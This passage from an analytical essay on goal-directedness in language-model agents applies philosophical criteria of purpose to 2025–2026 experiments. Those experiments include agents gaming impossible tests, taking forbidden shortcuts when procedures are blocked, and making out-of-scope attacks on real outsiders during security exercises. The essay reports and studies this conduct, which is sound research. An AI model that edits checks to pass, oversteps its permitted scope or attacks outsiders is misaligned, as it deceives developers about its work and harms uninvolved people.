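3. So language-model agents are purposive in that sense.

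The words "in that sense" limit the conclusion to the claim that agents meet a behavioral criterion. Anyone who thinks a marble in a bowl is a counterexample to the first premise will reject the argument no matter how agents behave. The second premise is factual, and experimenters can test it by blocking an agent's route and observing what it does.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an AI can't become good at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, without behaving more as if it wanted something. Unexpected obstacles keep disrupting plans, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would rarely finish. A system that does finish must keep returning to the same target, which is all Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A chess program shows a little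 of this because it can win whatever its opponent plays. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

Soares called the point almost a tautology. That is about right for tasks full of surprises, but a task's length alone shows little. A payroll program may carry out thousands of steps every month and still stop at the first missing file. Success at a long task is evidence of wanting in his sense only if things went wrong along the way and the agent dealt with them. An agent can want something in this sense even if it will pursue something else as soon as the next user asks, because the second premise concerns what it does within a single task. Similarly, a thermostat holds the temperature on its dial even though anyone can turn the dial.

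### Tests that no correct program can pass

Suppose a specification asks for a program that recognizes prime numbers, but one of the tests requires it to reject 7. A correct program will fail this test, so any program that passes all the tests violates the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds tasks like this from two existing collections, one of short algorithmic problems and one of repairs to real software. Its "one-off" tasks change the expected result of a single test, while its "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts another.

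The standard instructions told each model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues defined a model's cheating rate as the share of impossible tasks it passed anyway. If we suppose the goal state is a set of passing tests, the contradiction between the specification and the tests is a perturbation that blocks the ordinary route to it, and the cheating rate measures how often the model found another route.

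They tested eight models, all from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off repairs. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent, and o3 passed 49 percent. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Pass rates also depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off algorithmic problems.

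The rates for repairs are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused these tasks, excluded 54 of 348 one-off repairs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken the test files. An agent that fixed a broken file and then passed would presumably have been counted as cheating.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Stricter instructions.** On the conflicting algorithmic problems, GPT-5 and o3 both had rates above 85 percent when the instructions only told them to implement the specification and not to change the tests. Telling them also to stop at a flawed test, and not to shape the program around it, reduced the rates to 1 percent and 33 percent. On the conflicting repairs, stricter wording made less difference. GPT-5 fell from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55 to 50.
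- **Repeated attempts.** Letting models submit several times, with a report of the failed tests after each attempt, raised the average rate on conflicting repairs from 33 to 38 percent.
- **A way to stop.** In the main experiment, a model that had noticed the flaw still had to go on taking turns. When it could flag the problem for a human and end the task, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

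The effect of the option to stop suggests that GPT-5 and o3 often carried on partly because they had no other way to finish.

### Later models

Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 short programming tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

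Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used a workaround in 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol used one in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. In a later extension, Kimi K3 used a workaround in 69 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120 of its runs. Across GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate rose from 68 to 86 percent when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, but a threat of shutdown made no difference.

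Ozer and Nti also added a short instruction telling the agent to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and report it. With this instruction, none of the seven models used a workaround in 280 runs. In the matching runs without it, the five models that had used workarounds did so 88 percent of the time. Their persistence in getting the tests to pass therefore depended heavily on whether the instructions let them finish with a test still failing.

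The rates have both risen and fallen as models have improved. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared models on tasks they appeared to have passed. On one set of software repairs, the share of these tasks in which the model broke the rules rose from 1.9 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates then dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

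A plainly impossible task can also leave an agent unsure what its user wants. If a test is obviously wrong, the agent might think it helpful to fix it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave agents hard tasks that looked possible, with clues pointing to help that an honest worker would not use. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the nine agents tried to use this help at rates ranging from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

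An agent's rate on one kind of task was a poor guide to its rate on another. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 62 percent in mathematical research and 0 in five other categories. GPT-6 Sol's was 0 in software engineering and 100 percent in creative writing. Because Phan and colleagues did not compare each task with an easier version, these rates don't show whether difficulty caused the behavior. One example suggests that it may have. After a checker had rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, and then looked at it.

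Two findings about how difficulty affects shortcut-taking seem to conflict. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty programming tasks, found that more of the models tended to take shortcuts on tasks at the limit of their ability. Zhong and colleagues found higher rates of shortcuts on impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. A plausible explanation is that difficulty makes the ordinary route more likely to fail but also makes a workaround harder to find. In an impossible task the ordinary route always fails, so only the second effect remains.

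### Out-of-scope actions in security exercises

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, concerns exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each exercise has rules and a defined scope. Every model AISI examined sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI considers these lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

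The models often tried several methods, sometimes within one run. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, triggering a security alert but doing no damage. But the rates count attempts, not successes, and they do not separate runs where the intended route had failed from runs where it was still open. They are better evidence that models will leave the permitted route than that they do so because it is blocked.

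### Blocking a route on purpose

Testing whether a blocked route causes a workaround requires also running the same task with the route open. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) made this comparison with ten models and seven office-like tasks, such as keeping an online service running on a limited budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. The researchers varied whether the procedure could succeed, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, and whether the shortcut would help. They ran each version 210 times.

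| Official procedure | Shortcut | Runs in which agents used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Blocked | Forbidden, useful | 37 |
| Open | Permitted, useful | 17 |
| Open | Permitted, useless | 1 |

Blocking the official procedure made agents about nine times as likely to use the forbidden shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 cases from all versions of the tasks, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official procedure first. Agents completed only 12 percent of the blocked tasks, compared with nearly 99 percent of the others. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all shortcut use, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used the shortcut. When a budget task could not be completed by the official procedure, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

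In another 2026 experiment, three coding agents had to fix a fault in a file they had no permission to change. They still got the failing tests to pass in 89 to 100 percent of runs.

Agents can legitimately get round some obstacles. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 225 requests for information from web pages. Each request had a version with no obstacle, a version in which the agent could not open the page but could find the information elsewhere, and a version in which it could not find it anywhere. In the last version, the right response was to say so and identify the problem. The nine kinds of obstacle included deleted pages, paywalls and failing servers. Across 13 models, average success fell from 89.4 percent without an obstacle to 43.7 percent with one.

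The second figure counts both reaching the goal and admitting defeat. Where another legitimate source existed, agents used it 35.2 percent of the time. On recordings of real websites they did so 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 95.5 percent of the time. The artificial websites were harder because a general search returned misleading look-alikes first, and a good source was on average 4.2 requests away. So whether an agent finds another route depends on both the agent and how well the route is hidden.

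### The definitions applied to the evidence

The feedback account requires an error signal, and a report that a test has failed can serve as one. Rates rose when models received such reports between submissions, but only slightly, perhaps because many agents could already run the tests themselves. Agents that used workarounds usually noticed the obstacle. In 97 percent of the cases that Ozer and Nti reviewed, the agent recognized in its written reasoning that the test contradicted the specification.

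If agents rely on feedback, they should do badly when it is missing. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocked tools that agents needed for long tasks and found especially large drops in performance when the tools failed silently. This fits the prediction, but an agent can also pass a coding task without feedback. If it reads the tests first and writes a passing program on its first attempt, it makes no corrections along the way, like a snake striking at a frog.

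Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires the response and the circumstance to share a common cause. In *Instrumental Choices*, that cause is the experimenters' decision to leave the official procedure open or block it, which determines the circumstance and influences which route the agent takes.

| Agent's route | Procedure open | Procedure blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure | Can finish the task | Cannot finish the task |
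| Shortcut | Can finish the task | Can finish the task |

Sommerhoff's strict condition on mismatched pairs is not met here, because the shortcut also works when the procedure is open. As with Romeo's spare route, the looser condition avoids this problem, because the official procedure works only when it is open. The agents' responses shifted in the right direction, and comparison with the control, a useless shortcut, suggests that they took the useful one because of where it led. But they switched in only 37 of 210 blocked runs, so the correlation was weak for the whole group and absent for the two models that never switched.

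GPT-5's behavior shows persistence, Nagel's first mark, only if the changed tests really stood in its way. Zhong and colleagues checked something very close to this. They kept a changed software-repair task only if both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program failed its tests. When GPT-5 passed, it had therefore done something that made up for the change. This is persistence relative to the goal of passing the tests, though GPT-5 failed on nearly half of the conflicting repairs.

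The evidence for plasticity, Nagel's second mark, comes from the four kinds of workaround that Zhong and colleagues identified. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 and o3 used each kind in more than 14 percent of their cheating cases, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs. The researchers then made the tests read-only, much as one might give someone a drug that holds the blood flow in her skin constant and see whether shivering still keeps her warm. Read-only tests were particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1 but did not stop the other kinds of workaround. Models that used several routes showed much more plasticity in Nagel's sense than a model that depended on one.

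### One workaround and a range of them

Striking workarounds are easy to find. GPT-5.6 Sol made a detected out-of-scope attempt in about one in eight of its security runs. If the runs were independent, someone who watched twenty would have about a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. But the definitions require a range of obstacles and a matching range of responses. The model that set off AISI's alert may have had such a range, but a single incident cannot show it.

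The experiments cover different parts of the range.

| Source | What stood in the way | Same task without the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Two kinds of contradictory test | Yes |
| Ozer and Nti | One contradictory test in each of 20 tasks | No |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A blocked procedure in each of seven tasks | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine kinds of barrier to a web page | Yes |
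| Phan and colleagues | Difficulty, in most of ten kinds of task | No |
| AISI | The difficulty of the exercise, and in one case an accidental fault | No |

These results show that many agents sometimes find another route, and that a few do so reliably against particular obstacles. That supports the second premise for those agents and obstacles, but not for language-model agents in general. We also can't pool the rows, because the models and instructions differ, and an agent that gets around a deleted web page may fail to get around a blocked budget procedure.

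*AgentHeal* includes nine kinds of barrier, but each task has one barrier or none, so it covers only ten of the 512 possible combinations. Agents at work may meet several obstacles in succession, and a system with only one spare route will look the same as a system with many until that route is also blocked. The comparison of editable and read-only tests is one step toward telling such systems apart.

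For the invoice program, a developer could lock the first file, then the second, then both, and record whether the agent still got the test to pass. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would stop, as Russell's beetle did, if someone else achieved the result.

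## Which end the workarounds serve

The agent in the invoice example met a locked file, wrote a different repair and made the failing test pass. This one success fits at least five ends:

- The test passes.
- The program no longer contains the fault.
- The developer is satisfied.
- The agent has obeyed the developer's instruction as she worded it.
- The agent has repeated a kind of behavior that training rewarded.

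A good repair usually achieves all five ends at once. To tell which one the agent is pursuing, an observer has to create a conflict between two of them and see which the agent keeps to, much as in Powers's test for what a system controls. The table gives a perturbation for each pair, and its last column shows whether the experiments on coding agents by Zhong and colleagues, Ozer and Nti, and Saebo and colleagues included it.

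| Ends compared | Perturbation | If the agent pursues the first | If the agent pursues the second | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes / fault repaired | Give the test a wrong expected total | It gets the test to pass anyway | It keeps the program correct and leaves the test failing | Yes: Zhong and colleagues, Ozer and Nti |
| Test passes / developer satisfied | Let the agent discover that the developer likes to hear about faulty tests, without telling it what to do | It gets the test to pass | It reports the test | Partly: Zhong and colleagues offered a way to report, but also told agents to use it |
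| Test passes / instruction obeyed | Add an instruction to leave faulty tests failing | It gets the test to pass anyway | It leaves the test failing | Yes: Zhong and colleagues, Ozer and Nti |
| Test passes / rewarded behavior | Block the kind of edit that training rewarded and leave another route open | It takes the other route | It keeps trying the same kind of edit | Partly: Zhong and colleagues blocked edits that some models favored, without knowing what training had rewarded |
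| Fault repaired / developer satisfied | Let the agent discover that the developer's past accounts depend on the faulty totals | It repairs the fault | It asks her first | No |
| Fault repaired / instruction obeyed | Ask for a change to the rounding rule when the fault is in the tax rate | It corrects the tax rate | It changes only the rounding rule | No |
| Fault repaired / rewarded behavior | Put part of the fault where no test can detect it | It repairs that part too | It stops when the tests pass | No |
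| Developer satisfied / instruction obeyed | Have the developer name the wrong test, in an obvious slip | It works on the test she meant, or asks | It works on the test she named | No |
| Developer satisfied / rewarded behavior | Have the developer mention that she needs the test to fail, as an example for trainees | It leaves the test failing | It gets the test to pass | No |
| Instruction obeyed / rewarded behavior | Give an instruction that conflicts with something the model learned in training | It follows the instruction | It does what it learned | Partly: Saebo and colleagues, with instructions that conflicted with privacy or security |

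Most of the predictions about rewarded behavior assume that training rewarded passing tests. If it rewarded obedience instead, an agent that repeated rewarded behavior would look like one that obeyed instructions, and the last perturbation would have to change to distinguish the two. Outside observers rarely know enough about a model's training to say which behavior it rewarded.

A developer could tell the five ends apart with at most three of the ten perturbations, provided that the agent had only one of those ends and pursued it consistently. She could begin with the wrong expected total. If the agent leaves the test failing, she could use the accounts that depend on the fault to find out whether it cares more about the repair or about her. If it gets the test to pass, she could add the instruction to leave faulty tests failing. If it still gets the test to pass, she could block the kind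 of edit it usually makes.

A perturbation can also change the result without revealing the agent's end. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, workarounds almost never succeeded, though the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Hiding the tests would block workarounds whatever the models were trying to achieve, because an agent can't shape a program around a test it can't see.

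### An end with an exception

Ozer and Nti's short instruction to leave the contradictory test failing and report it stopped every workaround, even by the five models that had often used them. With no workarounds in 280 runs, the true rate was probably no more than about 1 percent if the runs were independent. (They weren't fully independent, because the models worked on the same 20 tasks.)

This is strong evidence that those models, at least, did not have the end "pass the test whatever happens". An agent with that end would have treated the instruction as something to get around, like the locked file. The result fits a conditional end, such as passing the test unless someone says to leave it. It also fits the higher-level end of doing what the developer asked, with passing the test only a means.

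To separate these two ends, the developer could express the same wish in an unfamiliar way, such as by writing in the project's notes that she no longer trusts the test. An agent that makes an exception only for direct instructions would carry on, whereas one that was trying to do what she wanted would probably report the test or ask about it. One could add an exception to the conditional end to cover the notes, and another for every new case, but a long enough list would amount to doing what she wanted. Attributing the higher-level end is more useful because it lets us predict the exceptions before anyone tests them.

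It doesn't fit every result, though. GPT-5 often passed the tests in Zhong and colleagues' conflicting repair tasks despite an instruction to stop if a test was flawed, and it largely gave this up only when it had a way to end the task. GPT-5 may have been trying to do as it was asked and taken the repeated reports of failed tests as requests to continue. But if any message can count as a request, "doing what was asked" will fit almost any behavior. The explanation also works less well for Claude Opus 4.1, which changed its behavior much less when it had a way to stop.

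### Can a replaceable end be fixed?

If one sentence can replace an agent's end, it may seem that the end was never fixed, as the criteria require.

The case for calling an agent's goal fixed is that neither Braithwaite nor Nagel said how long a goal must last. Between one instruction and the next, an agent may correct many errors and try several routes to the same result, and an observer needs to know that result to predict the next attempt. Being easy to retarget does not count against a system either, since Flint treated this as one of the things that distinguish a thermostat from a marble in a bowl.

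One objection is that the new sentence looks like a perturbation. It would keep the test from passing unless the agent responded to it, and the agent does nothing, so by the definition of persistence the agent has failed. We can avoid this conclusion by saying that the sentence changed the agent's end, but if we may say so after every failure, no agent could ever fail the criterion of persistence.

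The solution is to state beforehand which inputs set the end. For a thermostat, this is the dial. For a coding agent, it might be the developer's messages, in which case error reports, locked files and other people's emails are all perturbations. This rule can be wrong. The trading agents of Arike and colleagues drifted from their goal after receiving emails that contained no order to change it, so their end was not fixed even within a run. Two models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to an old goal after the researchers rewrote their standing instructions, so those instructions did not set the end as supposed. But if an agent changes its end when the developer changes the instruction, and otherwise keeps to it despite a range of obstacles, I see no good reason in the definitions to deny that the end is fixed for that run.

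An observer also has to look at the part of the behavior that a new end would change, because the rest may stay the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone training for the Boston Marathon. If she also wants to avoid injury, she still goes on practice runs but lengthens them only gradually. Similarly, an agent that will report a faulty test still reads the program and runs the tests, and may differ from other agents only in its last step.

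### The October 2026 replays

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hidden-string exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

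During that run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. It might therefore have mistakenly believed that it was looking for the string by permitted means. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

When a long run fills a model's memory, the harness replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described the maintainer as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, and another program without internet access generated fictional results for Mythos 5's actions. The researchers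 ran 25 replays with each of nine amounts of added information. In another set, they added all 16 pieces and a section that explicitly prohibited the attack.

| Supposed end | With 16 facts added | With the facts and a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the string without harming outsiders | Stops | Stops |
| Find the string whatever happens | Continues | Continues |
| Find the string by any route that nobody has explicitly forbidden | Continues | Stops |
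| *What Mythos 5 did* | *Continued in 25 of 25 runs* | *Stopped in 22 of 25 runs* |

The results fit the conditional end best, as they did for the contradictory tests. The fit is imperfect, because Mythos 5 continued in three of the 25 runs despite the prohibition. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a user or developer would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, not in a summary of the model's earlier work, so it might have had more effect there.

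When the researchers interrupted the task to ask, about four added facts were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked just as often. Simple ignorance is therefore probably not the explanation, though this doesn't quite rule out that its end was to find the string without harming outsiders. It may have had the information and failed to use it while working. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A prohibition could then have worked by drawing the model's attention to the question of harm.

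Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation, "motivated reasoning" toward completing the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested. In one, it reasoned that the designers must have intended this route because the others looked blocked. An agent that reasons this way will treat any sufficiently effective obstacle as permission to go around it. The researchers suggest that training may have favored conclusions that let a model finish its task, which would make this a case of repeating rewarded behavior. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

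Other models behaved similarly in the replays, though Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outsider to the final stage in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The two zeros may reflect different ends. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers to attacking, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Making the attack easier would be a good way to distinguish these ends, since GPT-5.5 might then attack and Opus 5.5 should not. However, Opus 5.5 also showed much more awareness than Mythos 5 that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Its end might be to respect the limits of a task or to do well in such tests,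 and only a scenario it does not recognize as a test could distinguish the two.

### How far past behavior limits predictions

A developer would like to predict what an agent will do in situations she hasn't tried. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from behavior alone. They make four main assumptions:

1. The agent acts as if it has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what.
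2. In the setting where the observer has watched it, these beliefs correctly predict the effects of each decision. The paper calls this *grounding*.
3. The agent chooses the decision that its world model gives the highest expected value.
4. The observer can see the value that the agent is trying to maximize.

Even under these generous assumptions, the observer may be unable to rule out any decision in a new setting. Consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two-fifths of patients have that blood pressure without the drug. Among them, B always works and A works half the time.

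This group contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the treatments work on the other three-fifths of patients at that blood pressure. The agent may believe that B would be better for all of them or worse for all of them, which could add 0.6 or subtract 0.6, so its estimate of B's overall advantage could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since the estimate could be negative or positive, the observer can't tell which treatment the agent would choose.

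Suppose instead that four-fifths of patients had that blood pressure without the drug, and that the treatments worked equally well among them as before. B's advantage from this group would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the remaining fifth could change it by at most 0.2. The range would be 0.2 to 0.6, so the observer could rule out the agent choosing treatment A. The more the new setting resembles what the observer has already seen, the more she can predict. Bellot and colleagues also prove that experiments in several settings can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much earlier behavior she has seen.

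The fourth assumption matters most for workarounds. The medical AI might be maximizing its own measure of health rather than the one the observer sees. If we assume nothing about how the two are related, the range for B's advantage widens to −1 to 1, which rules nothing out. If at least 90 percent of the successes the observer sees also count as successes on the agent's measure, the range is −0.64 to 0.82.

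A developer who has watched an agent pass a thousand sound tests is in a similar position. In all those runs, passing the test and repairing the fault went together, so she can't infer what the agent will do when a test is wrong without assuming which of the two it values. She would learn more from a few runs with wrong tests than from another thousand with sound ones.

These limits concern what an observer can rule out for certain. The ranges include every world model that fits the data, however strange, so someone with good reasons to think some of those models unlikely can often make a useful prediction. But language-model agents don't always make the best decision by their own standards, and Bellot and colleagues show that allowing for such mistakes makes it harder to rule anything out.

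### Ends with the details left open

The five ends are coarse. "The test passes" might mean that it passes once, passes on every computer, or still passes next month. Each added condition gives a different goal, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely we describe goals applies here too. They also ask what follows from a goal, for instance whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy a mouse whose goal is to obtain it. They argue that measures of goal-directedness assume that someone can list the possible goals and specify them precisely, which is impractical outside toy examples.

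The number of possible goals grows quickly with the number of details, but an observer doesn't have to test every goal. If a goal leaves ten details open, and the agent might require, avoid or ignore each one, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of it. The observer can instead test each detail separately, by offering the agent one result with the detail and one without it to see whether it accepts each. If the details don't affect one another and the agent is consistent, 20 trials would cover all ten, though they couldn't show that there is no eleventh detail.

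Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in those numbers, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Other methods might have succeeded, though, and Arghal and colleagues' probes did recover some information from a model's activity during a run. Anyone could probably also have told the networks apart by testing their behavior, giving them examples of both tasks and seeing which they got right.

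*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. On this view, whether a goal is meaningful depends on a reference frame, and the choice of frame is arbitrary. That seems harmless for the rock, because neither description helps us predict anything new. But "pass the test" and "repair the fault" predict different results from the coding agent when the test is wrong, so the choice between them is not arbitrary once someone has observed what the agent does in that case.

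Sometimes an agent may have no settled end to discover, just as a developer who asks for a passing test may not have decided what she would want if the test were wrong. Ozer and Nti's results suggest something like this, since three of their models used more workarounds when the prompt described failure and criticism, although the program and the test stayed the same. If such details can affect which end an agent pursues, an experiment that sets two ends against each other may partly create the preference it finds.

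## Which system has the purpose: the model, the harness or the user

When the invoice agent's second repair makes the test pass, we could credit the result to the language model, to the model with its harness, or to both plus the developer who asked for the repair. We can't use the criteria to choose among these systems, because each criterion applies to a system that an observer has already marked off from its surroundings. But which system we choose can affect whether the criteria are met. Nagel required that the changes that make a system persistent occur within it. If a harness automatically resends a failed command, the model with its harness has made up for the failure, but the model alone has not.

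Engineers usually count the harness as part of the agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states this as the equation Agent = Model + Harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) connects that equation with the older idea of an agent as a goal-directed loop. An agent has to be such a loop, and engineers build it from a model and a harness.

*Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, proposes the more general rule that a collection of parts is an agent to the extent that the parts are integrated well enough to achieve goals on a different scale from their own. This fits the engineers' choice, because a harness can run a test and a model can write a repair, but it takes both to turn a failing program into a working one.

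### Three boundaries

A language model receives and returns text. The refusal and the developer's request reach it only because the harness includes them in the next call. The model varies the means, since it writes the second repair, but the error signal and the goal come from outside the model.

However, a single call can contain a smaller loop. A model that reasons in writing may draft a repair, detect that it would break something else, and draft another. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the text serves as a short-lived memory. The error signal in this loop is the model's evaluation of its draft.

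With the harness included, the loop runs through the real program and its tests. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that much of the control then lies outside the model, including what counts as success, when to stop and how to recover from errors. Tolman and Russell treated stopping on success as a mark of purpose, but if the harness ends the run as soon as the test passes, the stop is evidence about the harness. To learn about the model, we would have to remove that rule and see whether the model kept editing a program that already worked.

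The goal may lie outside the model too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a simulated town where the agents' beliefs, desires and plans are written in files that the model reads. Someone could replace the model without changing the goals.

If we include the developer, the system gains another source of error signals, because she may read the repair and dislike it. It also gains new means, since she can unlock the file or try a different model. This system easily meets the criteria, but that shows little about the agent, because the developer would meet them on her own.

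| System | Where the error signal arises | What varies the means | What holds the end fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Mostly outside, in the refusal and the failed test | The model | The request, which the harness sends with every call |
| Model and harness | In the results that the harness collects | The model, using the tools that the harness provides | The stored request, and any rule about when to stop |
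| Model, harness and developer | Also in the developer's reading of the repair | Also the developer | The developer's intention, which outlasts the run |

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness's boundary as not always sharp, and counts permissions as part of the harness. If the rule that locked the first file belongs to the harness, the refusal comes from inside the agent. It is still a perturbation, since perturbations can also arise inside a system.

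Changing one part at a time shows what each contributes. GPT-5 worked around impossible tests far less often once Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to end the task, so its earlier rate depended partly on the harness. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so the effect of the harness also depended on the model. A reported workaround rate for GPT-5 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

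### A program that reruns a random generator

Suppose a much simpler program has a list of 1,000 possible edits to the invoice software. It picks one at random, applies it to a fresh copy, runs the test, and repeats this until the test passes. Five of the edits would work, so it needs 200 tries on average. If the developer locks a file and rules out four of those five, the average rises to 1,000 tries, but the program still eventually finds the edit that works.

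This program continues after failure, varies its means, can succeed in more than one way and stops when it succeeds, so it meets most of the criteria on Russell's list. But each of the main definitions requires something it lacks.

| Account | What the program has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman | It continues until the test passes | Docility: its thousandth try is no better than its first |
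| Rosenblueth and colleagues | The test result determines whether it continues | The result does not direct the next edit |
| Sommerhoff | The edit it finally keeps suits the locked file | Before the test passes, an edit suits the circumstances only by luck |
| Braithwaite | With unlimited time, it succeeds whenever any edit on the list would work | With a deadline, it often fails in those same circumstances |
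| Nagel | It makes up for the lock by running for longer | Nothing else in it changes to compensate |
| Lee and McShea | It reaches the goal | Its choices are no better than chance, so P is 0 |
| Kenton and colleagues | It has a rule for choosing edits | It would not change the rule if the edits had different effects |

The deadline makes a large difference. With 100 tries, the program has about a 39 percent chance of success before the lock and a 10 percent chance after it. Ashby's homeostat also tried settings at random, but unlike the rerun program, which only searches, it then used the setting that worked to correct later disturbances.

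An agent that reads the refusal can do better. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 edits are in the locked file, including the four working edits that the lock ruled out. An agent that avoids this file has 200 edits left, one of which works. If it chooses among them at random, it needs 200 tries on average, the same as before the lock, so using this one piece of information fully makes up for the perturbation. A language-model agent can usually do much better, because it can work out from the error message which edits are worth trying.

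Whether it does so in a particular run is a factual question. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes *feedback blindness*, a failure in which an agent adds the test report to its record but then produces the same plan as before. Such an agent is close to the rerun program, except that it has a better generator. If each try had a 30 percent chance of success regardless of earlier results, at least one of ten tries would succeed 97 percent of the time. An observer who recorded only the final result could not distinguish this from correction. To tell them apart, she could replace the error reports with the word "failed" alone and see whether the next tries got worse.

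It also matters which part keeps the run going. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists "continuation patterns", which keep an agent working, among the parts of a harness. If the harness restarts the model every time the model stops before finishing the task, the model supplies the variety in the attempts and the harness supplies the persistence. The two together might then meet a criterion that neither meets alone. This supports the conclusion of *Interrogating artificial agency* that judging whether an AI system is an agent requires looking at its architecture as well as its behavior.

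### Stateless models in a steady loop

In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that adding a harness is enough. They argue that before we credit something with plans or goals, we must be able to identify it and later recognize it as the same thing. A language model makes this difficult. It is *stateless*, so it keeps no record from one call to the next. Its replies vary randomly, small changes in wording can alter them greatly, and it interacts with the world only through text.

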